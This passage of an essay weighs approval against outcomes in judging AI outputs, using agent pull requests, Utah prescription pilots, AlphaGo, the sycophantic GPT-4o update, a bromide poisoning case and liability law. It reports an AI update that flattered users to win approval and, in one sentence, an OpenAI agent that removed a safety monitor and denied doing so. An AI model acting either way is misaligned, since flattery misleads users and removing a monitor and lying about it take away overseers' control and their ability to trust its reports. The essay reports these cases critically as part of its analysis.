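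One remedy uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) traces it to the work on bail. Suppose each batch of 1,000 recommendations is assigned at random to one of two reviewers. The strict reviewer accepts 600, of which 60 fail, and the lenient one accepts 800, of which 95 fail. If the lenient reviewer accepts everything the strict one would, 35 of the extra 200 failed, or 17.5%. Since a switch is worth making at any risk below 25%, the strict reviewer should accept more. But the comparison gives no information about the 200 that both reject. Those could contain 45 failures or 165, so either of the table's possibilities could still be true.

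*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that a model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to cases that people always turn down. To give the model something to learn from in these cases, some researchers treat a case as a failure if several experts consistently reject it. However, if the experts share a mistake, the model will copy it.

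A more cautious approach is to calculate the best and worst cases. If all 400 rejected recommendations would have worked, the failure rate for the full 1,000 is 6%, and if all would have failed, it is 46%. Such a range is often too wide to support a conclusion. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such bounds for situations where the decision-maker had information that is missing from the data.

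The most direct remedy is to accept a few rejected outputs at random and see what happens. If the firms try 20 of the 400 and 4 fail, the estimated failure rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. A larger trial would narrow the range but cause more failures. Hospitals could not use this method for treatments that their doctors thought might kill patients.

### Forecasts that score themselves

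A hurricane's path does not depend on whether anybody approves of the forecast, so meteorologists can score every forecast, including those that nobody acted on. They can check a five-day forecast after only five days, and they can test a new model on old storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports a test on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, in which the company's model predicted storms three days ahead as accurately as earlier models had predicted them two days ahead.

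The model has done well on new storms too. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), it predicted storms' paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model through September 6. Its five-day path forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the Center's. A method that combines several models and corrects their biases predicted strength best.

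Even here, the score doesn't measure how steady a forecast is. DeepMind's model had the lowest errors for the path of Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its predictions jumped around from one run to the next. The center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials must decide on evacuations. Someone told to leave, then to stay, then to leave again may do worse than someone with a steadier but slightly less accurate forecast. To find out, researchers would need to measure what people did, which takes longer than measuring where the storm went.

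### Accepted code, months later

Feedback is slower in software projects. A coding agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge or reject it. If a merged change causes problems, they may later revert it, restoring the old code.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days each. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives the agents' merge rates for the same collection.

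| Who wrote the change | Share merged | Share of merged changes later reverted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could explain. Codex had both the highest merge rate and the lowest revert rate. If the agents' proposals had been equally good, stricter selection should have left fewer bad changes among those merged, so Codex's proposals were probably better or its tasks easier. People choose which agent to use for which job, so we can't tell which from the data. The agents are more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

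The revert count is a rough measure. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for mentions of reverting. This misses problems that somebody fixed without mentioning a revert, and might count reverts of unrelated changes to the same file.

More than half of Copilot's proposals have no later record. Inspecting them directly helps a little. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent. The others may still have been unwanted or broken in less obvious ways, but counting every rejection as a bad output would be a mistake.

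Acceptance isn't a reliable sign of quality either. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reached this conclusion after examining 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, many of which introduced new problems. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers often miss recurring weaknesses in the security patches they merge, while rejecting others for minor issues. But Kraishan found patterns that can indicate a security flaw in a smaller share of agents' pull requests (2.9%) than of people's (4.6%). Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, though its pull requests were about eight times as large as the others.

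Studies of how long code survives after a merge disagree, partly because they follow it for different periods, from three days to a year. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways. Code from agents that work under human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The choice of method changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction.

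The results for Devin, which works on its own, depended on the method. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across projects and counted each line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single edit can change hundreds of lines. Once the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels. No analysis found a difference between Devin's code and human code within the same project.

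Even a reliable survival rate would not show whether a change was a repair or an improvement. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Xia and Miller in which agents' code lasted about as long as people's, but developers fixed defects in it at a 49% higher rate. That result depended on how the researchers distinguished repairs from other changes.

### Prescriptions in Utah

In medicine, a bad output can do harm before anyone can measure it. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from approved creams and other topical treatments. It can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

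Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the company's account of the stages:

| Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards |
| Later patients | A sample, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

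Accounts differ on the timing of the reviews. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. Lund describes reviews at least weekly, then a review of a 10% sample each month.

To reach the next stage, the system must have 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The rule combines approval with consequences, but the first stage may last only four weeks, and acne treatments often take two or three months to work. The state may have to decide on the second stage before anyone knows how many patients got better. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients check in every week and the company sends the state monthly reports that include outcomes, so those results should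 arrive later.

At 95% agreement, about 5 in every 100 patients in the second stage would start a treatment that a physician would have changed. A few days or weeks on the wrong cream usually leads to irritation or no improvement, and the physician can then correct the treatment.

Sampling is a weaker check on mistakes that patients don't notice. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets 5 of them wrong without causing an obvious side effect. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five.

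Utah had already approved a pilot in which AI from another company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for hypertension, diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Wrongly renewing a blood pressure drug can do more harm than choosing the wrong acne cream, so renewals are not necessarily safer than new prescriptions, even though a doctor has already chosen the drug.

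### When review can come afterwards

Reviewing an output before anyone uses it is worth the trouble when

$$p\,q\,L\,(1-r) > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the output is harmful, $q$ is the chance that a reviewer would stop it, and $L$ is the loss if nobody ever corrected it. A later review would still prevent or repair a share $r$ of that loss, and $c$ is the extra burden of reviewing first, including the delay to the user.

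Suppose an acne prescription has a 5% chance of being wrong, an error causes a loss of $100, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and a later review would recover 75% of the loss. Reviewing first is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 × 0.25 = $1 per patient, which is less than a few minutes of a physician's time costs. If a drug instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a permanent injury, which we value at $1 million, a later review can't repair the injury. The share of the loss it recovers, $r$, is therefore zero, and reviewing first is worth 0.001 × 0.8 × $1 million = $800 per patient.

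Reviewing more often afterwards can protect later patients from irreversible harm, but it can't help a patient who has already suffered it. A clean record is also weak evidence that such harm won't occur. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients without a case, several times as many as Utah's first two stages include.

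The calculation also treats outputs one at a time, but an AI system can repeat the same mistake. A system that issues 1,000 prescriptions a day could repeat an error 7,000 times before a weekly review finds it. Leaving review until after outputs are used is therefore safer when mistakes show up quickly, are reversible, and reach few people in the meantime. A software project can meet these conditions by releasing a change to a few users first, although reverting the change won't recover customer data it has already leaked.

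Fast feedback doesn't replace the need to assess an AI's output before acting on it. DeepMind's hurricane forecasts are scored within days, but forecasters at the National Hurricane Center still weigh them before issuing an official forecast, because a score that arrives after the storm is too late to help a town that wasn't warned.

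## Cases in which the first judgment was overturned

Forecasters who discount an AI's predicted storm track learn within days whether the track was accurate. Few other AI outputs are checked so regularly, so much of what people know about overturned judgments comes from individual cases. These cases are most useful when the record includes what people knew at each stage, because we can then ask whether the first judgment was wrong or only unlucky.

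### A move that looked like a mistake

On March 10, 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the second of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On the English-language broadcast, one commentator called AlphaGo's move 37 very strange, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said the move went against all conventional teaching. AlphaGo won, and Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) credits it with several creative moves that surprised the experts.

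AlphaGo's own calculations put the chance of a human choosing the move at one in ten thousand. That figure is easy to mistake for an estimate of how good the move was. As Google DeepMind explains, AlphaGo had one network for selecting moves, which first learned from thousands of expert games, and another for predicting the winner. Its search combined the two by giving each move $a$ in a position $s$ the score

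$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated chance of winning after the move, $P$ is the probability that an expert would play it, and $N$ is how often the search has already tried it. A conventional move with a $P$ of 30% starts with a bonus $u$ 3,000 times as large as Move 37's. But a move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, and after 2,999 tries of the conventional move the two bonuses are equal. From then on, the estimated chance of winning matters more and more. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that Move 37's estimate must have been very high to overcome such a low probability.

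Go involves no chance or hidden information, so bad luck can't explain the commentators' mistake. Their doubts were reasonable given what human players had learned, but anyone who could have calculated far enough ahead would have judged the move correctly at the time.

The win alone is weaker evidence for Move 37 than it seems, because AlphaGo played about a hundred moves that day and might have won with an ordinary one at move 37. The rules of Go are fixed, so anyone with a strong program can set up the position again and play it out both ways, whereas a firm can't rerun a year with a different supplier. If Move 37 won 56% of 10,000 such games and the conventional move won 53% of another 10,000, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

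Lee may not have needed the result of the game to judge the move favourably. He said that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, and that he changed his mind when he saw this move. He said this afterwards, though, and may have remembered his first reaction as more favourable than it was.

After the match, the developers wrote that AlphaGo could find solutions that people "either have been trained not to play or would not consider" (quoted on History of Information). Expertise can therefore lead a judge to reject a good output, which is a drawback for methods like MONA that train on an overseer's forecasts.

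### An update that users liked

The first judges approved of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's second account of the episode shows in detail what the company knew at each point.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Its behaviour tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off | Decided to launch |
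| April 24–25 | No new findings reported | Released the update to everyone |
| April 26–27 | Early usage, user feedback and internal signals showed by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended | Changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday |
| April 28 | The same | Began restoring the previous version, which took about a day |

OpenAI describes the launch as "the wrong call". Outcome bias could make that verdict too harsh. How much the testers' unease should have counted before the launch depends partly on how often testers feel uneasy about sound updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. The chance that an update is faulty if it makes them uneasy is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%. If they feel uneasy about 60% of the sound updates instead, the chance is only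 13%. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had been right in the past.

Either figure seems to justify delaying the launch a few days to look for the fault. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, also discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) the day before the withdrawal that the Spec had an entire section on the subject. The launch was therefore more than unlucky, because OpenAI knew about the problem and could have tested for it.

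The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI compared the old and new versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used each version. Flattery could improve all three measures. Training had already rewarded thumbs-up clicks, so the trial partly measured something the model had been trained to get.

Further judgment mostly reversed the first verdict. Many more people used the model, some of them disliked what they saw, and the staff looked again. Two days of use can't show how a sycophantic adviser affects someone's marriage or savings, and neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a count of people harmed. The consequences are largely unrecorded, although the case is often described as one in which they prevailed over approval.

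The two accounts also propose somewhat different remedies. In the first, alongside its promise about long-term satisfaction, OpenAI said it would change its training and instructions and let users choose among several default personalities. The second account's list of improvements doesn't mention long-term satisfaction. Most of its changes concern the decision to release a model:

- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
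- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when user trials look good.
- Hands-on testing by experts counts for more.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.

These are better ways of judging by approval at the time. They would probably have caught this update, but they wouldn't detect a harm that neither experts nor users can recognise in a conversation.

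### A poisoning without a transcript

Doctors documented the harm in the bromide case precisely, but nobody has the AI's output. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

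The first clue was a blood test that seemed to show too much chloride. Large amounts of bromide register as chloride in the laboratory's test, and his doctors and poison control specialists concluded that bromide was the most likely cause. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. As he recovered over three weeks, he told his doctors that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

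Bromide was a common ingredient in sedatives in the early twentieth century, when doctors thought it contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. Anyone who ate it instead of salt for months would probably fall ill.

ChatGPT's answer is harder to judge, because his doctors never saw the conversation. If he asked what to eat instead of salt, an answer that named bromide was dangerous from the start. If he asked about a cleaning product, the same answer might have been reasonable, and the mistake was eating the bromide. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, and his doctors think the advice was probably meant for a purpose such as cleaning. The amount of bromide in his blood would be the same in either case, so we can't tell from it which question he asked.

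The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, to see what the man might have been told. The reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes it plausible that the man got a similar answer, but his was a different conversation and he may have used version 4.0.

His doctors compare the chatbot with a medical expert, who would almost certainly not have suggested sodium bromide. Without ChatGPT, the man might have kept searching on his own. He had found only advice about cutting down on sodium, so he might never have thought of bromide. But he was already distilling his own water and eating so restrictively that he lacked several vitamins, so he might have tried some other experiment.

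He was slow to change his mind about the advice, even after it made him ill. He developed acne, tiredness, insomnia and severe thirst, but he blamed his neighbour, and at first he told the hospital he took no supplements. If someone had surveyed him in the second month, he could easily have said he was satisfied with the advice.

When Live Science asked OpenAI for comment for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms under which its services aren't meant for treating health conditions and users shouldn't rely on them as a sole source. This leaves users to judge the answers themselves, but the man missed the danger even though he had studied nutrition in college.

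### Cancer alerts that doctors set aside

Clear cases of people rejecting an AI output that proved right are much harder to find, partly because of the selective labels problem. Breast screening is a promising place to look, since hospitals keep the images and a cancer the doctor missed usually becomes apparent eventually.

In a Stockholm trial called ScreenTrustCAD, an AI read the mammograms of about 55,000 women alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports how often clinicians recalled a woman for further tests, depending on which reader had flagged her mammogram.

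| Who flagged the image | Share of women recalled |
|---|---|
| Only the AI | 4.6% |
| Only one radiologist | 14.2% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% |

Clinicians therefore set aside more than 95% of the alerts that came from the AI alone, although DOTmed says the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. But when a radiologist flagged an image, they recalled the patient far more often if the AI had flagged it too, though such images may also have looked more suspicious.

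The recall rates don't show how many of the rejected alerts were correct. If 1% were, then out of every 1,000 alerts from the AI alone, clinicians would have missed 9 or 10 cancers and spared about 944 healthy women a recall. Whether that is a good policy depends on how harmful a delayed diagnosis is compared with a needless recall. Even if the AI was right about a woman whose cancer appeared later, the clinicians might still have followed a sensible rule.

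Yvonne Cook's case is close to the kind we want, but the judgment overturned was the medical staff's own, not their judgment of an AI output. According to The Independent's *How AI uncovered tiny tumour during routine cancer screening* (2026), staff first missed her small, aggressive tumour, and an AI tool called Mia found it. Her doctors acted on the alert instead of overruling it, and she benefited. The tool took part in the screening of 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland and led to 11 additional cancer diagnoses, about one for every 990 women.

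Other studies run an AI on old images after a cancer has appeared. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes a 41-year-old woman whose scan a radiologist read as negative. Ten months later she found a lump that was an invasive cancer. When researchers ran an AI on the original scan, it marked the site of the cancer, with scores of 81 and 75 on the two views. The AI had not been part of her care, so no doctor had dismissed this alert.

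UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* describes a similar study, in which the AI flagged 76% of mammograms that doctors had read as normal before a cancer appeared. Even with that detection rate, most of the women flagged could be healthy. Suppose that one woman in 1,000 has a cancer that doctors miss, and that the AI also flags 30% of healthy women. Among 10,000 women, it would flag about 8 of the 10 missed cancers and about 3,000 healthy women, so fewer than 3 in every 1,000 flags would point to a missed cancer.

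The UCLA study also sorted the earlier images by whether a radiologist could have seen the cancer. In some, the reader had overlooked a visible sign. In others, the signs were too slight to act on, or the cancer was invisible on a mammogram. This is a practical way to separate misjudgments from reasonable judgments that turned out to be wrong. To limit hindsight bias, the reviewers should see these images mixed with images of healthy women.

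### Which cases people hear about

In a second example that RSNA published from the same research, a radiologist read a 58-year-old woman's scan as negative, and doctors found a cancer eight months later. The AI had also marked a lesion on this scan, but RSNA reports that it was in the other breast. If newspapers had reported only the first woman's case, readers would have thought the AI more reliable than it was.

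AlphaGo's games contain a similar pair. In the fourth game, three days after Move 37, Lee played an unusual and unexpected move, and AlphaGo replied badly. The commentators thought several of its next moves were mistakes, and they were right. AlphaGo lost the game, but those moves are far less well known than Move 37.

If AI outputs that prove right become well known more often than those that fail, people could greatly overestimate how often experts are wrong to reject them. Suppose experts reject 1,000 surprising outputs, of which 50 would have proved right. If half of the 50 become well known, but only 1% of the other 950 do, people will hear of 25 vindicated outputs and 9 or 10 failures. They will think the AI was right more than 70% of the time when experts rejected its outputs, while the true figure is 5%.

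About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, so one man's poisoning also can't show how often its health advice hurts someone or sends a sick person to a doctor in time. His case does show that a user can keep trusting a plan while it is poisoning him. Move 37 likewise shows that experts can misjudge an AI's output, but someone judging the next strange move needs to know how the other strange moves turned out.

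### What developers now write down

AI companies have begun to write down how a model should handle the difference between pleasing someone now and serving them later. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, that acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it. If the person has said they want to become a better programmer, doing all the work for them may not be in their interest.

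The standard is close to Christiano's idea of approval after long thought, but Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider the user's long-term flourishing. They warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms them in the long term. They are wary of paternalism too. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude should say so and then try to fix it the user's way. And they reject the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, which recognises that people lose out when they never receive a good output.

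Their aim that people leave a conversation "feeling better off" fits awkwardly with the rest, because a sycophantic answer can achieve it very well. Given the passage on reflection, they presumably mean a feeling that would survive more thought and better information, but a thumbs-up click can't show whether it would.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that deals most directly with approval. In it, OpenAI criticises a model that follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI also criticises a model that privately decides what someone really wants, because that replaces the person's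 judgment with the model's.

According to OpenAI, its model, which the Spec now calls GPT, should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, GPT can say so before sending it. But GPT should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

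OpenAI's rule differs from Christiano's proposal in who makes the decision. Suppose the small firm's assistant predicts that the owner, after a few hours' thought, would rather keep the old supplier. An approval-directed agent might keep the supplier without asking, if it expected the owner to rate that action highest. Under OpenAI's rule, the prediction is a reason to tell the owner about the 10% risk, and the owner still decides.

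Under the Spec, models should take account of foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Whether an answer meets this standard depends on the evidence available when the model answers. A full report on the supplier would meet it even if the supplier then failed, but an answer recommending bromide as a seasoning would not, even if nobody ate it.

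It is less clear what GPT should do when a warning fails and the likely regret is serious. The email is an easy case because a reminder delays the user by a few seconds. A user who is about to leave a secure job may already have thought about it for months and might find a third warning insulting. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

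A written standard also has to change how the model behaves. The section on sycophancy didn't prevent the April 2025 update, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models still don't fully reflect the new Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before publishing the new Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

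## Negligence and strict liability as models for judging AI

When a model breaks its published rules, people who are harmed may sue for compensation. Courts have long had to decide whether liability should depend on how someone made a choice or on its consequences. Under negligence, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, given what they could have known. Under strict liability, it asks only whether the defendant's product or activity caused the harm.

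### The price of a precaution

Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of an accident, $P$, times the loss, $L$. It is careless to leave out the precaution if

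$$B < PL$$

The probability and the loss depend on the circumstances, so leaving a barge unattended may be reasonable on a calm day and careless in a storm. Hand didn't demand every possible precaution, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

Suppose a developer runs a chatbot that answers a million questions about medicines a year, and a serious injury causes a $1 million loss. The developer could add an automatic check for dangerous doses. It could also pay pharmacists to review the riskiest answers.

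| Precautions | Yearly cost | Chance of a serious injury | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Automatic check | $20,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Check and pharmacists | $55,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $65,000 |

Neither precaution removes the risk entirely, so $P$ has to be the amount by which each one lowers the chance of injury. The check costs $20,000 and prevents an expected loss of $60,000, so leaving it out would be careless. The pharmacists cost another $35,000 and prevent an expected loss of only $30,000, so the developer can reasonably do without them. If the developer has installed the check and somebody still gets hurt, the developer owes nothing under negligence.

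### Care and levels of activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives that the two rules create. Shavell assumed that people care only about average gains and losses, and that the legal system costs nothing to run. Under strict liability, the developer pays for its precautions and for every injury, so it bears the full amount in the last column and chooses the automatic check. Under negligence, it pays $20,000 a year with the check and expects to pay $100,000 without it, so it makes the same choice.

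The rules differ in how much of the activity they encourage. With the check in place, each answer costs the developer 2 cents in precautions and causes an expected loss of 4 cents. Suppose the answer to an idle question is worth only 5 cents to the person asking. Answering it costs 6 cents in total, which is more than the answer is worth. Under negligence the developer will answer anyway, because it pays only the 2 cents. Under strict liability it pays all 6 cents and has a reason to stop answering such questions.

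A court could in principle find it negligent to answer idle questions at all. But it would have to know what each use of the chatbot is worth, and courts rarely try to work this out.

Shavell's argument is strongest when the injured people are strangers to the business, because customers who know the risk will consider it when deciding whether to buy. An answer worth 5 cents that carries 4 cents of expected harm is worth only 1 cent to them, so they won't pay 2 cents for it. But the man who ate sodium bromide for three months plainly didn't know the risk, and users who trust a sycophantic adviser may not either.

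Strict liability instead gives users less reason to be careful. A user who expects full compensation has less reason to read the label on the bottle, for example. Courts can reduce the payment if the user was careless, but that doesn't affect how often people use the chatbot. Neither rule gives both developers and users the right incentives about how widely to offer the chatbot and how often to use it.

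American courts usually apply strict liability to an activity only if it is both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. This requirement matters for AI because a risky use of chatbots could escape strict liability by becoming popular.

### When the court knows how the story ended

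The formula requires the probability of the accident as it stood beforehand, but courts estimate that probability afterwards, when hindsight may inflate their estimate, as in the Duluth flood experiment.

Suppose a court that knows about an injury doubles its estimate of each probability in the chatbot example. Pharmacists then appear to cut the chance of injury from 8% to 2%. That reduction is worth $60,000 and costs an extra $35,000, so the court will find the developer careless for having only the check. A developer that expects this can pay $55,000 for both precautions and avoid liability, or pay $20,000 for the check and an average of $40,000 in damages. The first option is cheaper, so it hires the pharmacists, and society spends $5,000 a year more than it needs to.

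If the pharmacists cost an extra $50,000 instead, the court would still demand them, but the developer would find it cheaper to pay for the injuries. Negligence would then work much like strict liability, as the legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski argued in 1998.

Under strict liability proper, the court doesn't have to estimate how likely the injury was, so this bias can't distort the result. But the court still has to decide what caused the injury, and someone who knows that a patient died after asking a chatbot for advice may also be too quick to believe that the advice caused the death.

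### What the defendant should have known

Product liability in the United States is called strict, but a court usually has to find a defect before the maker pays. In disputes over design, the court weighs the product's dangers against its usefulness. The legal scholars John Wade and Page Keeton disagreed about which dangers to count. Wade would have counted those that could be known when the maker sold the product, while Keeton would have counted those known by the time of the trial.

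A hypothetical app that checks photographs of moles for cancer misses a melanoma in 2026. In 2028, before the trial, researchers discover that a common sunscreen makes such apps miss tumours, which nobody could have known earlier. The app is defective under Keeton's test if this danger outweighs its usefulness, but Wade's test excludes the discovery because it came too late. Keeton's test is closer to fact-relative rightness, though even at trial a court can use only the facts discovered by then.

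New Jersey's highest court tried both approaches. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), it refused to let asbestos companies argue that the danger had been undiscoverable. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about an antibiotic that discoloured children's teeth, it limited *Beshada* to its facts and judged the company by what was knowable when it distributed the drug. But it made the company prove that the knowledge had been unavailable. This is a sensible compromise for AI too, since developers hold most of the test results on their systems.

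In Europe, the development-risk defence protects makers who prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at the relevant time. The test is the state of science, not what the particular company knew. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice added that the knowledge must have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European maker couldn't be expected to find. The court filing against North raises the same problem. Such research may come to count as accessible as AI systems make obscure papers in any language easy to find.

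Courts are much more lenient towards company directors. Under the American business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis, and don't hold a bad result against them. The protection depends on how the directors decided. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had breached their duty by approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, with hardly any information about its value, even though the price was well above the shares' trading price.

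| Rule | Knowledge that counts |
|---|---|
| Negligence | What a reasonable person would have known when acting |
| Wade's test | Dangers that could be known at the time of sale |
| Keeton's test | Dangers known by the time of the trial |
| Development-risk defence | Accessible scientific knowledge at a date set by law |
| Business judgment rule | What the directors reasonably informed themselves of before deciding |

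Medical law has a separate rule for approval. A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing about its risks generally can't sue just because one of those risks occurred. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that a doctor who leaves out an important risk can be liable if a prudent patient would have refused the operation knowing of it. The court didn't want to rely on the patient's own account of what they would have decided, because the injury might influence it.

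Under this rule, the owner who was told about the 10% chance of failure accepted the risk. If the owner wasn't told and a prudent owner would have refused, the approval is no defense. A firm that could easily absorb the loss would have accepted the risk even if told, so the omission didn't cause its loss, even though the assistant misled it.

### Software under European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the older rules still apply to earlier products. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

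Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. They can't find an AI system defective only because a better one came out between its release and the trial.

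The Directive keeps the development-risk defence, but the maker must now show that nobody could have discovered the defect either when the product was released or while it remained under the maker's control. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers may stay under that control throughout its use. For such a system, the important date is close to the date of the injury, which leaves much less room for Wade and Keeton to disagree. The maker also can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after release if it came from an update, or from the lack of one needed for safety.

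Someone hurt by a complicated AI system may be unable to show what went wrong inside it. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

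The Directive also sets time limits on claims. People have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

The Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. The small firm couldn't recover its $30,000, because only natural persons can claim and the supplier's failure didn't injure anyone or damage such property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It adds that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

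Bad advice raises a harder problem. In 2021 the European Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who had a toxic reaction after following an Austrian newspaper column. The column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was a service unconnected with the paper it was printed on. The new Directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer about bromide is information too. The user could reply that the software's function is to produce answers, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. I find the user's argument stronger, but courts will have to decide.

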